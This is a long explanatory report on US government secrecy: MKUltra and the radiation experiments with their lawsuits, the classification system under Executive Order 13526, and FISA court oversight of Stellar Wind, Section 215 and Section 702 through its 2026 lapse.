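The surviving evidence suggests that MKUltra did not teach the CIA to program assassins or extract the truth with a drug, as popular accounts claim. Gottlieb reported in 1960 that no effective truth serum or knockout pill was known to exist. Three years later, the inspector general found little change, apart from some progress in using drugs to support ordinary interrogation. In eight years the CIA had used disabling drugs in only nine operations, and some officers refused on moral grounds to use them. A 1952 memo does call two ARTICHOKE interrogations "entirely successful" and describes one as ending in total amnesia, but those assessments came from the people who carried out the interrogations.

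A forensic team that exhumed Olson's body in 1994 found a head injury that its leader thought Olson had suffered before the fall, and his sons believe the CIA murdered him. Manhattan prosecutors investigated but charged nobody. The evidence establishes that CIA officers drugged Olson without his consent and concealed it, but not that anyone pushed him.

Writers often overstate the CIA's role in the Montreal experiments. Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist at the Allan Memorial Institute, tried to erase and rebuild his patients' behavior with drugs, electroshock and long periods of induced sleep. The CIA funded him through the Human Ecology Society, but he also had grants from the Canadian government. Éducaloi's *A Class Action for Victims of the MKULTRA Program*, a Quebec legal guide, places these treatments within MKUltra from 1948, five years before the program existed.

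### What the victims obtained

President Gerald Ford apologized to Olson's family in 1975, and Congress paid them $750,000 the following year. Olson's sons sued in 2012, but a federal judge dismissed the case, finding that they had sued too late and that the earlier settlement barred much of their claim.

Most victims would have needed the CIA's help to learn who had experimented on them, but in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could keep the researchers' names secret. Two members of the public had requested the names of MKUltra's researchers and institutions. The CIA released the names of the 59 institutions that consented and withheld the rest. The court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom the CIA's director had a legal duty to protect, even if the agency could have obtained their work without promising secrecy. It also let the CIA withhold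 an institution's name if disclosing it might help someone identify a researcher.

In 1958, Army sergeant James Stanley volunteered to test protective clothing, but the Army secretly gave him LSD instead, in a program separate from MKUltra. He found out in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to take part in a follow-up study. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he could not seek damages from the officials responsible, because his injuries arose from military service and such lawsuits would interfere with military discipline. Congress later passed a special law for him, under which he received about $400,000.

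Velma Orlikow and other Canadian former patients of Cameron sued the CIA in the United States, and the agency settled in 1988 for $750,000. Canada began paying former patients in 1992 without admitting legal responsibility. Alison Steel's father applied for a payment on behalf of her mother, one of Cameron's patients, and the government refused. Steel renewed the claim and won a settlement in 2017.

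Steel then sued for the harm to her own childhood, along with 50 relatives of other patients. The Quebec Superior Court's *Judgment Dismissing Steel Action* ended the case in October 2025. Steel had argued that earlier defeats in court convinced the families they had no right to sue. The judge expressed sympathy but ruled that the three-year limit began when Steel learned the facts, regardless of what she believed about the law. She had read her mother's medical file by April 2015 but did not sue until February 2019.

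A separate class action, also begun in 2019, is still under way. It originally included the US government, but Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that the United States was immune because a 1982 law on suing foreign states did not apply retroactively, CTV News' *MK-ULTRA mind-control experiments* reported. The Supreme Court of Canada (2024) declined to hear an appeal. In July 2025 a judge authorized the case against the Royal Victoria Hospital, McGill University and the Canadian government. The Quebec Court of Appeal's *Judgment Rejecting Permission to Appeal* (2025) refused the hospital's request to challenge that decision in November, so the case can proceed towards trial. So far the courts have found only that the patients have an arguable case. Even if the patients prove fault, each class member will have to prove that he or she was a victim.

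### The radiation experiments

Far more records survived from another set of secret government experiments. In 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, and agencies searched their archives to help it. In 1995 it reported that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material that were unlikely to have hurt anyone, but some were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, in nearly every case without telling them what it was.

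The papers included an April 1947 memo from an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb project. The official told staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In 1963 the CIA's inspector general also worried about public opinion, but he was describing a risk to a program that the CIA also had intelligence reasons to hide. The reason given for secrecy in the 1947 memo was fear of embarrassment and lawsuits, which today's classification rules forbid as grounds for keeping information secret.

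Secrecy could also hide rules meant to protect people. In February 1953 the secretary of defense ordered the armed services to obtain written consent from the subjects of research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. The order was in force when the Army gave Stanley LSD, but it was top secret, so many of the researchers it applied to may never have seen it.

The committee recommended a personal apology and compensation for people who had lost the chance to seek redress because officials hid information from them to avoid embarrassment or liability. Clinton apologized publicly when he received the report. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million for injecting 12 people with plutonium or uranium. Nearly all of them had died by then, and most of the money went to their families.

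## Deciding what to classify

Classification is the first check on a secret program because it determines who can take part in the others. The president sets almost all of the rules. Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) was still in force in late 2026, and any president could replace it without asking Congress.

### The damage test

An official may classify information under the order if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence activities, foreign relations, and science related to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

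Officials set the classification level by the damage they expect the information's release to cause. Information is confidential if its release would cause "damage", secret if the damage would be "serious", and top secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The order does not define the difference between serious and exceptionally grave. Officials with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and those with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

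Officials must be able to describe the damage, but they do not have to write the description down. They must state a reason on the document, though citing one of the eight categories is enough. Someone reviewing the decision years later may learn only that it concerned intelligence activities.

The order forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The 1947 radiation memo openly gave that kind of reason, but few officials would put one in writing today. The ban also depends on motive, so an official who classifies an illegal program to protect real intelligence sources has not broken it.

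### Original and derivative classification

Only a small group of officials may make the initial decision that something is secret, called original classification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, put their number at 1,674 in its *2018 Report to the President*.

Other cleared staff classify derivatively, by carrying existing markings into new documents. An analyst who summarizes a secret cable marks the summary secret. For new material, the analyst consults a classification guide, where an original classifier has set out what to protect and at what level. A document that draws on several sources gets the latest of their declassification dates.

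According to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, or roughly 845 for each original decision. A mistake in a classification guide can therefore be repeated in many derivative decisions. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine guides and found eight deficient, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Three of them failed to give specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

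### Special access programs

Anyone who reads classified information must have a clearance, a need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. If officials think these controls are too weak, they can create a special access program, which limits a compartment of information to a short list of approved people.

Only the heads of a few departments, the Director of National Intelligence and their principal deputies can create a special access program, unless the president authorizes someone else. To do so, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal controls are inadequate. They must review each program every year, so the official who approved a program may also decide whether it continues.

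ISOO's director has a right to access these programs, but an agency head can exclude all but one of the director's staff. For programs that are "extraordinarily sensitive and vulnerable", the agency head can exclude the entire staff, which would leave the director to assess a complex program alone.

### Declassification and challenges

Every original classification decision must include a date or event that ends the secrecy. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25. Historically valuable records are supposed to be declassified automatically at 25 years, but agencies can claim exemptions, for example to protect human sources or codes. In practice, staff read the files first. In 2017, agencies reviewed 83 million pages under automatic declassification and declassified 55 percent of them.

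People who hold classified information can challenge a marking they think is wrong, and the order tells agencies to protect them from retaliation. If the agency refuses to change the marking, they can appeal to a panel of officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House. Few people use the procedure. Of the 721 formal challenges in 2017, 677 came from the Defense Department and only three from the six main intelligence agencies. The original marking stayed in place in 638 cases and was changed at least partly in 58. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) pointed out that about a quarter of agencies had no procedure for challenges.

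Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification. Of the requests they closed in 2017, agencies granted 51 percent in full and 40 percent in part. The appeals panel had upheld agencies' decisions in full only 7 percent of the time, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). But the panel decided only 38 cases in fiscal year 2018 and ended the year with 1,217 waiting, which would take about 32 years to clear at that rate.

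A requester has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. This is a serious obstacle when the program's existence is secret, and the agency may also refuse to say whether such a record exists. If the panel orders a release, the agency head can appeal to the president. The order itself does not give anyone a right to sue.

### Why officials mark too much

Under the order, an official can be reprimanded, suspended or dismissed for negligently releasing a secret or for negligently classifying something improperly. Releasing a secret can also lead to prosecution, but classifying too much is not a crime. Unnecessary secrecy is also harder to notice, because the people who would have used the information do not know it exists.

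Agencies have done little to correct this imbalance. The order requires performance reviews to cover how staff handle classified information, but ISOO found that many agencies had still not complied nearly a decade later. Its 2017 report also suggested that reviewers of old files were mostly following their instructions correctly. The instructions were too cautious, so punishing careless individuals would not have solved the problem.

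### What the counts show

The counts below come from ISOO's reports for 2001, 2004 and 2017, a National Archives announcement of the 2016 figures, and Price's (2015) summary in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 260,678 | 32.8 million |
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15.3 million |
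| 2014 | 46,800 | 77.5 million |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49.4 million |

Original decisions fell sharply after 2004, while derivative decisions rose and then fell again. The derivative figures are too unreliable to show how much secrecy grew, because agencies estimated them from samples and ISOO acknowledged that it had trouble analyzing them accurately. Aftergood (2006), a researcher on government secrecy, described the 2004 total of 15.6 million decisions as a record, although ISOO had originally reported more than twice as many for 2001. Changes in how agencies counted may explain much of the variation in the figures.

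ISOO dropped these counts from its 2018 report. Its director, Mark Bradley, wrote that after analyzing the agencies' data he had concluded that the office needed more uniform and accurate ways to collect it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) describes the old data as effectively useless. ISOO still reports the number of original classifiers and has resumed reporting on spending, but it no longer counts classification decisions across the government.

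The government spent an estimated $18.39 billion on classification in 2017, up $1.5 billion from the year before, and contractors spent another $1.49 billion. Most of the government's money went to vetting people and protecting buildings and computer systems, so the total does not show how much unnecessary secrecy costs. According to the Director of National Intelligence, about 5.1 million people held or were eligible for a security clearance in 2013, and about 4 million in 2017.

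### Estimates of overclassification

Officials have given high estimates of how much information the government classifies unnecessarily. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, put the share classified unnecessarily at about half, and William Leonard, then ISOO's director, thought it might be higher.

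The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created to study government secrecy, reported in 1997. The best-known estimate in its report came from Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, who said that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets.

None of these figures came from a random sample of documents. Kean had read files on one subject, after an attack that had already made much of it public. Haave and Leonard were answering a legislator's question, and McDaniel was drawing on experience. They may also have been estimating different things, since a report with one sensitive paragraph could count as properly classified or as mostly overclassified.

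Still, these people had handled many secrets, and several had worked for the agencies they were criticizing. Their agreement is good evidence that overclassification is a large problem, but not that the share is 50, 75 or 90 percent. The rate of successful challenges can't establish the share either, because people choose which markings to contest. The release of old files has a similar limit, since a document may have deserved protection when it was new. A better measure would require independent reviewers to examine a random sample of recent classification decisions. Even they might disagree, as the CIA and the State Department often do about whether a document is safe to release.

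### The case for broad secrecy

The best argument for classifying information generously is that nobody can be sure what an adversary already knows. A travel date, a hotel and a job title may each be harmless, but a foreign security service might use them together to work out which of its officials had met an American. Releasing one detail too many could get a source killed, and the government cannot undo the disclosure. When President Donald Trump said in 2026 that one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official warned of "getting people killed" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*).

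Obama's order adopts a limited form of this argument, allowing officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that would itself meet the damage test. In *CIA v. Sims*, the Supreme Court went further and let the CIA withhold individual facts, such as an institution's name, on the same reasoning.

This wider version is hard to limit because almost any fact could be the missing piece, and an outsider cannot prove otherwise without seeing the secrets that fact might reveal. Broad secrecy can also harm security. ISOO told the president in 2018 that too much classification was keeping agencies from sharing information they needed to respond to threats.

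### Information that is born secret

Nuclear information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. Information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is classified from the moment it exists, unless the government has decided to release it. Under this "born secret" rule, no official has to identify any damage that disclosure would cause, and the rule can cover the work of a private scientist who has never seen a government file.

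The government tested the rule in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They cite an early success for scientific secrecy from 1940, when physicists working in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it. But the physicists withheld their result voluntarily, before the Act existed, so the episode is better evidence for keeping some research secret than for a law that compels secrecy.

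The existing executive order would not cover most private AI research, because the government does not own or control it. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, which would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts presume that a ban on publishing research is unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

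That would be difficult for a paper on a more efficient training method. The method might contribute to a dangerous system only years later, and it would have many harmless uses in the meantime. The law on software is also unsettled. In the 1990s a federal court accepted that an academic's encryption program was protected speech, but the litigation produced no binding precedent. These doubts mainly concern private work. The government can already classify AI research that it conducts or commissions, if the research meets the order's other conditions.

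### Reform since 2023

The Moynihan Commission wanted Congress to write the rules for classification into law and require a demonstrable need for each secret. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 but left the main standards to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* covers the act.

A Senate bill introduced in 2023 would have defined the main terms of classification in law and given ISOO a statutory basis, so that a president could not abolish it by order. A House bill that year would have written into law limits on who may classify information. A bipartisan bill in 2024 also sought clearer standards. By September 2026 Congress had still not taken over the rules, and the Knight Institute was urging it to act on the commission's recommendation. The institute also proposed fining senior leaders of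 agencies that habitually overclassify and paying staff who bring successful challenges, which would address the imbalance in incentives.

In 2023, ISOO's director recommended abolishing the confidential level and replacing automatic declassification, which could not keep up with the volume of records. Two years later, ISOO was still discussing reforms with White House staff.

In November 2026 the Pentagon was introducing an automated system to manage its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* records that the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises Congress and the president, also discussed an Air Force tool called the Automated Classification Management Environment that month. Software could make markings more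 consistent, but if it relies on deficient classification guides, it will repeat their mistakes faster.

The Pentagon has also asked Congress to let the defense secretary exempt some sensitive but unclassified records from public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. Officials could then withhold those records without showing that their release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, which is the test for classification.

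## Approving surveillance in a secret court after 2001

Classification limits who can know about a program, but a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, must know about much of the intelligence surveillance inside the United States. The chief justice selects the court's eleven members from ordinary federal district judges, and they serve on it part-time. A single judge decides most cases.

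### How the court approves one target

When the FBI suspects that someone in the United States works for a foreign intelligence service, an agent sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, and Justice Department lawyers turn it into an application for surveillance. A senior official certifies that gathering foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the surveillance. Before the Patriot Act, it had to be "the purpose", which courts took to mean the main one. The attorney general or a deputy approves the application. The court's staff lawyers then review it and may send back questions before a judge rules.

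According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the phone line or account in question. The government does not have to show that a crime has occurred, though for an American, acting as a foreign agent usually involves one. An order against an American normally lasts 90 days, after which the government can apply to renew it.

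Neither the target of a FISA application nor a lawyer for the target appears before the court. The same is true when police apply for an ordinary search warrant, but a criminal defendant can usually read that application later and challenge it. Most FISA targets never face charges and never learn of the surveillance. In 2025 the agencies had about 606 targets under individual orders, and the government notified defendants in six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain FISA evidence. Because the government is normally the only party before the court, it is normally the only one to appeal. The three-judge court that reviews the FISA court's decisions heard its first case in 2002, 24 years after Congress created it.

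### How the court approves a yearly program

Under Section 702, the judge approves rules but never sees a list of targets. Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications describing the kinds of intelligence they want. These have covered foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The two officials also submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information, and searching what the agencies collect. The judge decides whether the certifications and rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

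NSA staff then choose the targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad and likely to have foreign intelligence. The government orders US companies to hand over communications linked to particular phone numbers or email addresses. Justice Department lawyers review the choice of targets afterwards and report mistakes to the court.

| | Individual order | Section 702 certification |
|---|---|---|
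| What the judge reviews | Evidence about a particular target | Categories of intelligence and the agencies' rules |
| Who can be a target | Foreign powers and their agents, including Americans | Foreigners believed to be abroad |
| Usual limit | 90 days for an American | One year |
| Orders in 2025, including denials | 278 | 3 |
| Estimated targets in 2025 | 606 | 349,823 |

The argument for the looser procedure is that the targets are foreigners outside the country, whom the Fourth Amendment does not generally protect. But foreigners write to Americans, and the agencies keep those messages too. The government has never published an estimate of how many of these messages it holds. The judge therefore has to use the yearly review to protect many Americans whom nobody targeted and whose cases no judge considers individually.

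### Stellar Wind

On October 4, 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to bypass the FISA court in a four-part surveillance program code-named Stellar Wind. Two parts collected the contents of phone calls and internet messages when the NSA believed that one party was abroad and that at least one party had links to terrorism. The other two collected bulk records of who had called or emailed whom, largely without regard to whether those people were suspected of anything.

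FISA made the court's procedure the only way to conduct this kind of surveillance, so the program needed a legal theory for overriding the statute. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to gather intelligence in wartime. His opinions did not mention that FISA already addressed wartime by allowing surveillance without a warrant for fifteen days after Congress declares war. Nobody in his office could have pointed out the omission, because the White House had cleared no one else there, including Yoo's superior, to know of the program. The White House also refused to let the NSA's lawyers read his analysis.

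The FISA court's presiding judge learned of Stellar Wind in January 2002, and a successor learned of it that May. They could take steps to keep information from the program out of ordinary applications, but nobody had asked them to approve the program itself. The other judges were not told about it until after The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005.

The program's first serious legal opposition came from inside the executive branch. Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in late 2003, got clearance for himself and a colleague, and concluded that Yoo's reasoning could not support parts of the program, above all the bulk collection of internet records. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program's legality. Two White House officials went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's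 signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the program anyway on March 11, and his White House counsel signed in the attorney general's place.

Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials prepared to resign. Bush gave way after meeting Comey and Mueller the next day, and about two weeks later the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk. The episode fits Pozen's point about the value of sharing secrets with lawyers whose first duty is to the law. But the dissenters objected to only parts of the program, and the public did not learn of the dispute for more than a year. They also had leverage that few officials have, since mass resignations in an election year would have been hard to explain.

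The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 included a draft history of Stellar Wind by the NSA's inspector general. It described the program's four kinds of collection, the companies' cooperation, and how the government later moved each part under the FISA court.

### What "relevant" came to mean

The collection of internet records stopped for only four months. In July 2004 the FISA court's presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, allowed it again under a provision written for devices that record the numbers dialed from a single telephone. In May 2006 another judge approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

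Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government argued that terrorists' calls were somewhere in the phone companies' records, and that the NSA could find the connections between them only by searching the whole collection. It considered every record relevant because the collection as a whole was useful, though it did not contend that most Americans' calls had anything to do with terrorism.

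Courts allow subpoenas that cover some irrelevant papers, but usually for a specific, limited inquiry, such as one into a company's accounts during a suspected fraud. The government's reading of "relevant" had no clear limit, because almost any large database might help find a terrorist. Under that reading, the word would restrict how the NSA used the records but not which ones it could take.

The court limited how analysts could use the phone records. An analyst could start a search only from a number reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group, and could follow its contacts for three steps. If every phone had 100 contacts, three steps from one number could still reach a million others.

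The first document published from Snowden's collection, in June 2013, was a FISA court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records "on an ongoing daily basis". The records showed numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. More than a dozen judges had renewed such orders by then, but the court did not fully explain its reading of Section 215 in writing until August 2013. Americans could read the statute but had no way to learn how the judges interpreted it, so they could not object to that interpretation or to the program. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican who had helped to write the Patriot Act, said that Congress had never intended this use of it.

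A federal appeals court rejected the government's interpretation of the law in May 2015. Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later with the USA Freedom Act. The act left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request them using a specific term, such as a phone number.

The wiretapping was harder to fit into the existing law. In January 2007 a FISA court judge approved orders that gave the NSA much of the say over which phone numbers to tap. When the orders came up for renewal that spring, a different judge rejected the legal theory behind them. That refusal forced the administration to seek a public vote in Congress on a power the president had been using in secret. Congress granted most of it, first in a temporary law in August 2007 and then in Section 702 in 2008.

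Snowden's documents also included slides about PRISM, the part of Section 702 surveillance that collects data from internet companies. The slides named nine, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. One slide referred to collection "directly from the servers", which journalists first took to mean that the NSA could take any data it wanted. The companies denied this, and later disclosures supported them, showing that they supplied data from specified accounts under legal orders.

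### Is the court a rubber stamp?

From 1979 to 2012, the government made nearly 34,000 applications to the FISA court, and the judges turned down 11. Critics often cite this as proof that the court approves whatever it receives. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the figures covered only final applications. Over three months that year, judges or their staff had required substantive changes to 24.4 percent of applications, and the government withdrew others it expected the court to reject. Judges also approve nearly all wiretap requests in ordinary criminal cases.

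Walton's reply is fair but limited, and two denials in 2025 show how the process works. In January a judge refused an FBI application involving a secret surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor. In February a judge rejected the new drug-trafficking certification because the CIA's and NSA's rules did not fully include FISA's stricter test for information about Americans. According to ODNI, the agencies changed the rules and the court approved them in April, so a count of final outcomes would record that program as approved.

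Still, neither an approval rate nor a modification rate can establish whether the judges had the facts. In several major cases they did not.

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking the rules for phone records since the orders began. Each day the NSA compared incoming records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. The NSA said its staff had thought the standard applied only to stored records, and that nobody at the agency had fully understood how the system worked. Walton concluded that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue, but for six months he made the NSA get the court's approval before searching for a number, except in emergencies.

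The internet-records program had a similar history. Almost every record the NSA gathered under it turned out to contain some information that the court had not authorized.

Under Section 702, the NSA collected some messages from the cables that carry internet traffic, a method called upstream collection. Its equipment sometimes picked up a whole bundle of messages, such as the contents of an inbox, because one of them mentioned a target's address. Some bundles contained only messages between people in the United States. In 2011 Judge John Bates estimated that the NSA was acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year, and ruled that its handling of them violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that this was "the third instance in less than three years" in which the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. The NSA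 separated out the riskiest material and agreed to delete it sooner, and Bates approved the new rules that November.

The judges acted firmly in these cases once they learned of the violations. But the court has no investigators, and the government told it about each violation years after the violation began. The agencies may have misled the court more often through confusion than by design, but the effect is much the same for a judge who relies on their descriptions.

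### Errors in FBI applications

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published a review of the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI had obtained four successive surveillance orders, and Horowitz found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, most of which made the case against Page look stronger than it was. For example, agents did not tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA, which was relevant to some of his dealings with Russians. When a colleague asked about this, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say Page had not been a source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two orders lacked a proper basis.

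Horowitz found no documents or testimony proving that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation. That left the possibility that Page's case was typical. His office sampled 29 other applications and looked for the files in which agents must keep support for each factual statement. In March 2020 it reported that four files were missing and that the other 25 all had apparent errors or unsupported facts, an average of about 20 per application. The department's lawyers later judged only a few of these to be material and maintained that the orders were valid. The sample is therefore good evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence that judges had approved surveillance they should have refused.

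A judge reading the application to surveil Page could hardly have noticed that a fact was missing. The inspector general noticed because his staff could compare the application with the FBI's files. The court had no opposing lawyer, who might have asked for those files.

### Adding another voice

In the USA Freedom Act of 2015, Congress required the court's judges to appoint an independent expert, known as an amicus curiae or friend of the court, in cases that raise a new or significant legal question, unless they find an appointment inappropriate. Congress also required the government to publish significant opinions, with deletions where necessary. An amicus can argue for privacy but does not represent the target, and does not normally take part in routine applications like those against Page.

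The advocates have made a difference on questions of law. In 2018 they helped persuade the court that the FBI was searching Section 702 material improperly. The bureau did not separately record which of its searches concerned Americans, and the government's revised proposal would not have changed this, according to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the government, which lost an appeal in 2019 and then changed the rules.

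The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 in 2024, dealt more directly with the failures in Page's case. Applications must now include information that weakens the case against the target, and officials must certify that the applications are accurate and complete. The judge who approved surveillance of an American should normally hear requests to extend it. Some members of Congress and their staff can attend the court's proceedings. The act also widened surveillance by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and enlarging the group of companies that the government can compel to help.

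### The FBI's searches for Americans

Once the government has lawfully collected a foreigner's messages, the FBI can search them using an American's name, phone number or email address, without a warrant. Defenders compare this to looking through files already in the office. Critics answer that the government avoided a warrant by saying it was not targeting Americans, and then searched the messages for them. In 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for most such searches failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. A federal judge in Brooklyn later ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for these searches. The case was on appeal when the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examined it.

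The FBI often broke even the looser rule, under which a search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A FISA court opinion of April 2022 described more than 278,000 improper searches, most from 2020 and early 2021. FBI staff looked up 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder. One analyst searched the names of 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to meet the rule.

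The FBI then tightened its system, and the 2024 law made many of the changes permanent. Staff must choose to include Section 702 material in a search, write down a reason, and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. With narrow exceptions, they can no longer run a search solely to find evidence of a crime. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days.

The reported number of FBI queries of Americans' data fell from 119,383 in the year to November 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. It rose to 7,413 in 2025, which is still 94 percent below the 2022 figure. ODNI calls the 2025 increase slight, while Nextgov/FCW's headline was *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The privacy board found 98.5 percent compliance with the latest rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The board credited the reforms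 with deterring unnecessary searches but worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper ones.

These figures count different search terms, not people or individual searches. Fifty searches for the same email address count once, while ten terms for one person count as ten. The figures can also be too high, because when staff run fifty searches together and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty.

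The more serious dispute is over searches that the FBI left out of its count. Its software had a filter, which The Volokh Conspiracy describes as a dropdown menu, that let staff narrow intercepted material to particular people. The dispute is partly about whether narrowing results this way is a new search. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that it is when the result is an American's messages. Because the FBI did not count or audit these uses, the center says, nobody can assume that the reported fall or the compliance rate is accurate.

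The Justice Department shut down that filter in 2024. But in March 2026 the FISA court objected to similar tools at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA, according to press accounts of a still-classified opinion. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported that the judge renewed the program anyway and that the Justice Department had decided to appeal the part about the filters. The FBI has almost certainly cut the searches it logs, because the new approvals make them slower and riskier for agents. Without a count of the filtered searches, the size of the overall fall is unknown.

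The public cannot read the court's March 2026 opinion. The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review a significant opinion for release. The government published the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) after 178 days. The period for the March 2026 opinion ended on September 13 without a release. In June, Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee, had told colleagues that the opinion described "serious abuses" and given them the details in a classified letter. He and Senator Adam Schiff later demanded an explanation by November 6, according to VPNLab.io's editorial team (2026). Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the delay is illegal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has sued, as PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling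 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* reports.

### The lapse of Section 702

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years, and Congress twice extended it briefly in the spring of 2026. Republicans who wanted changes then helped block a procedural vote in the Senate on June 5, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that many Democrats opposed an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. On June 11, the House failed to pass a short extension before members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The law lapsed the next day, and the June 11 vote appears to be the latest floor vote on renewal.

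Collection continued because Congress had provided that existing orders would outlast the statute. The FISA court approved the current certifications on March 17, 2026, and they expire by March 17, 2027. The court keeps its supervisory powers in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

Some supporters of renewal feared that companies would stop cooperating. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), companies could conceivably argue that nobody can compel them under an expired law. That argument would probably fail. When Yahoo refused an order during a similar lapse in 2008, the FISA court made it comply. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) adds that companies remain protected from lawsuits if they obey and face fines of at least $250,000 a day if they don't.

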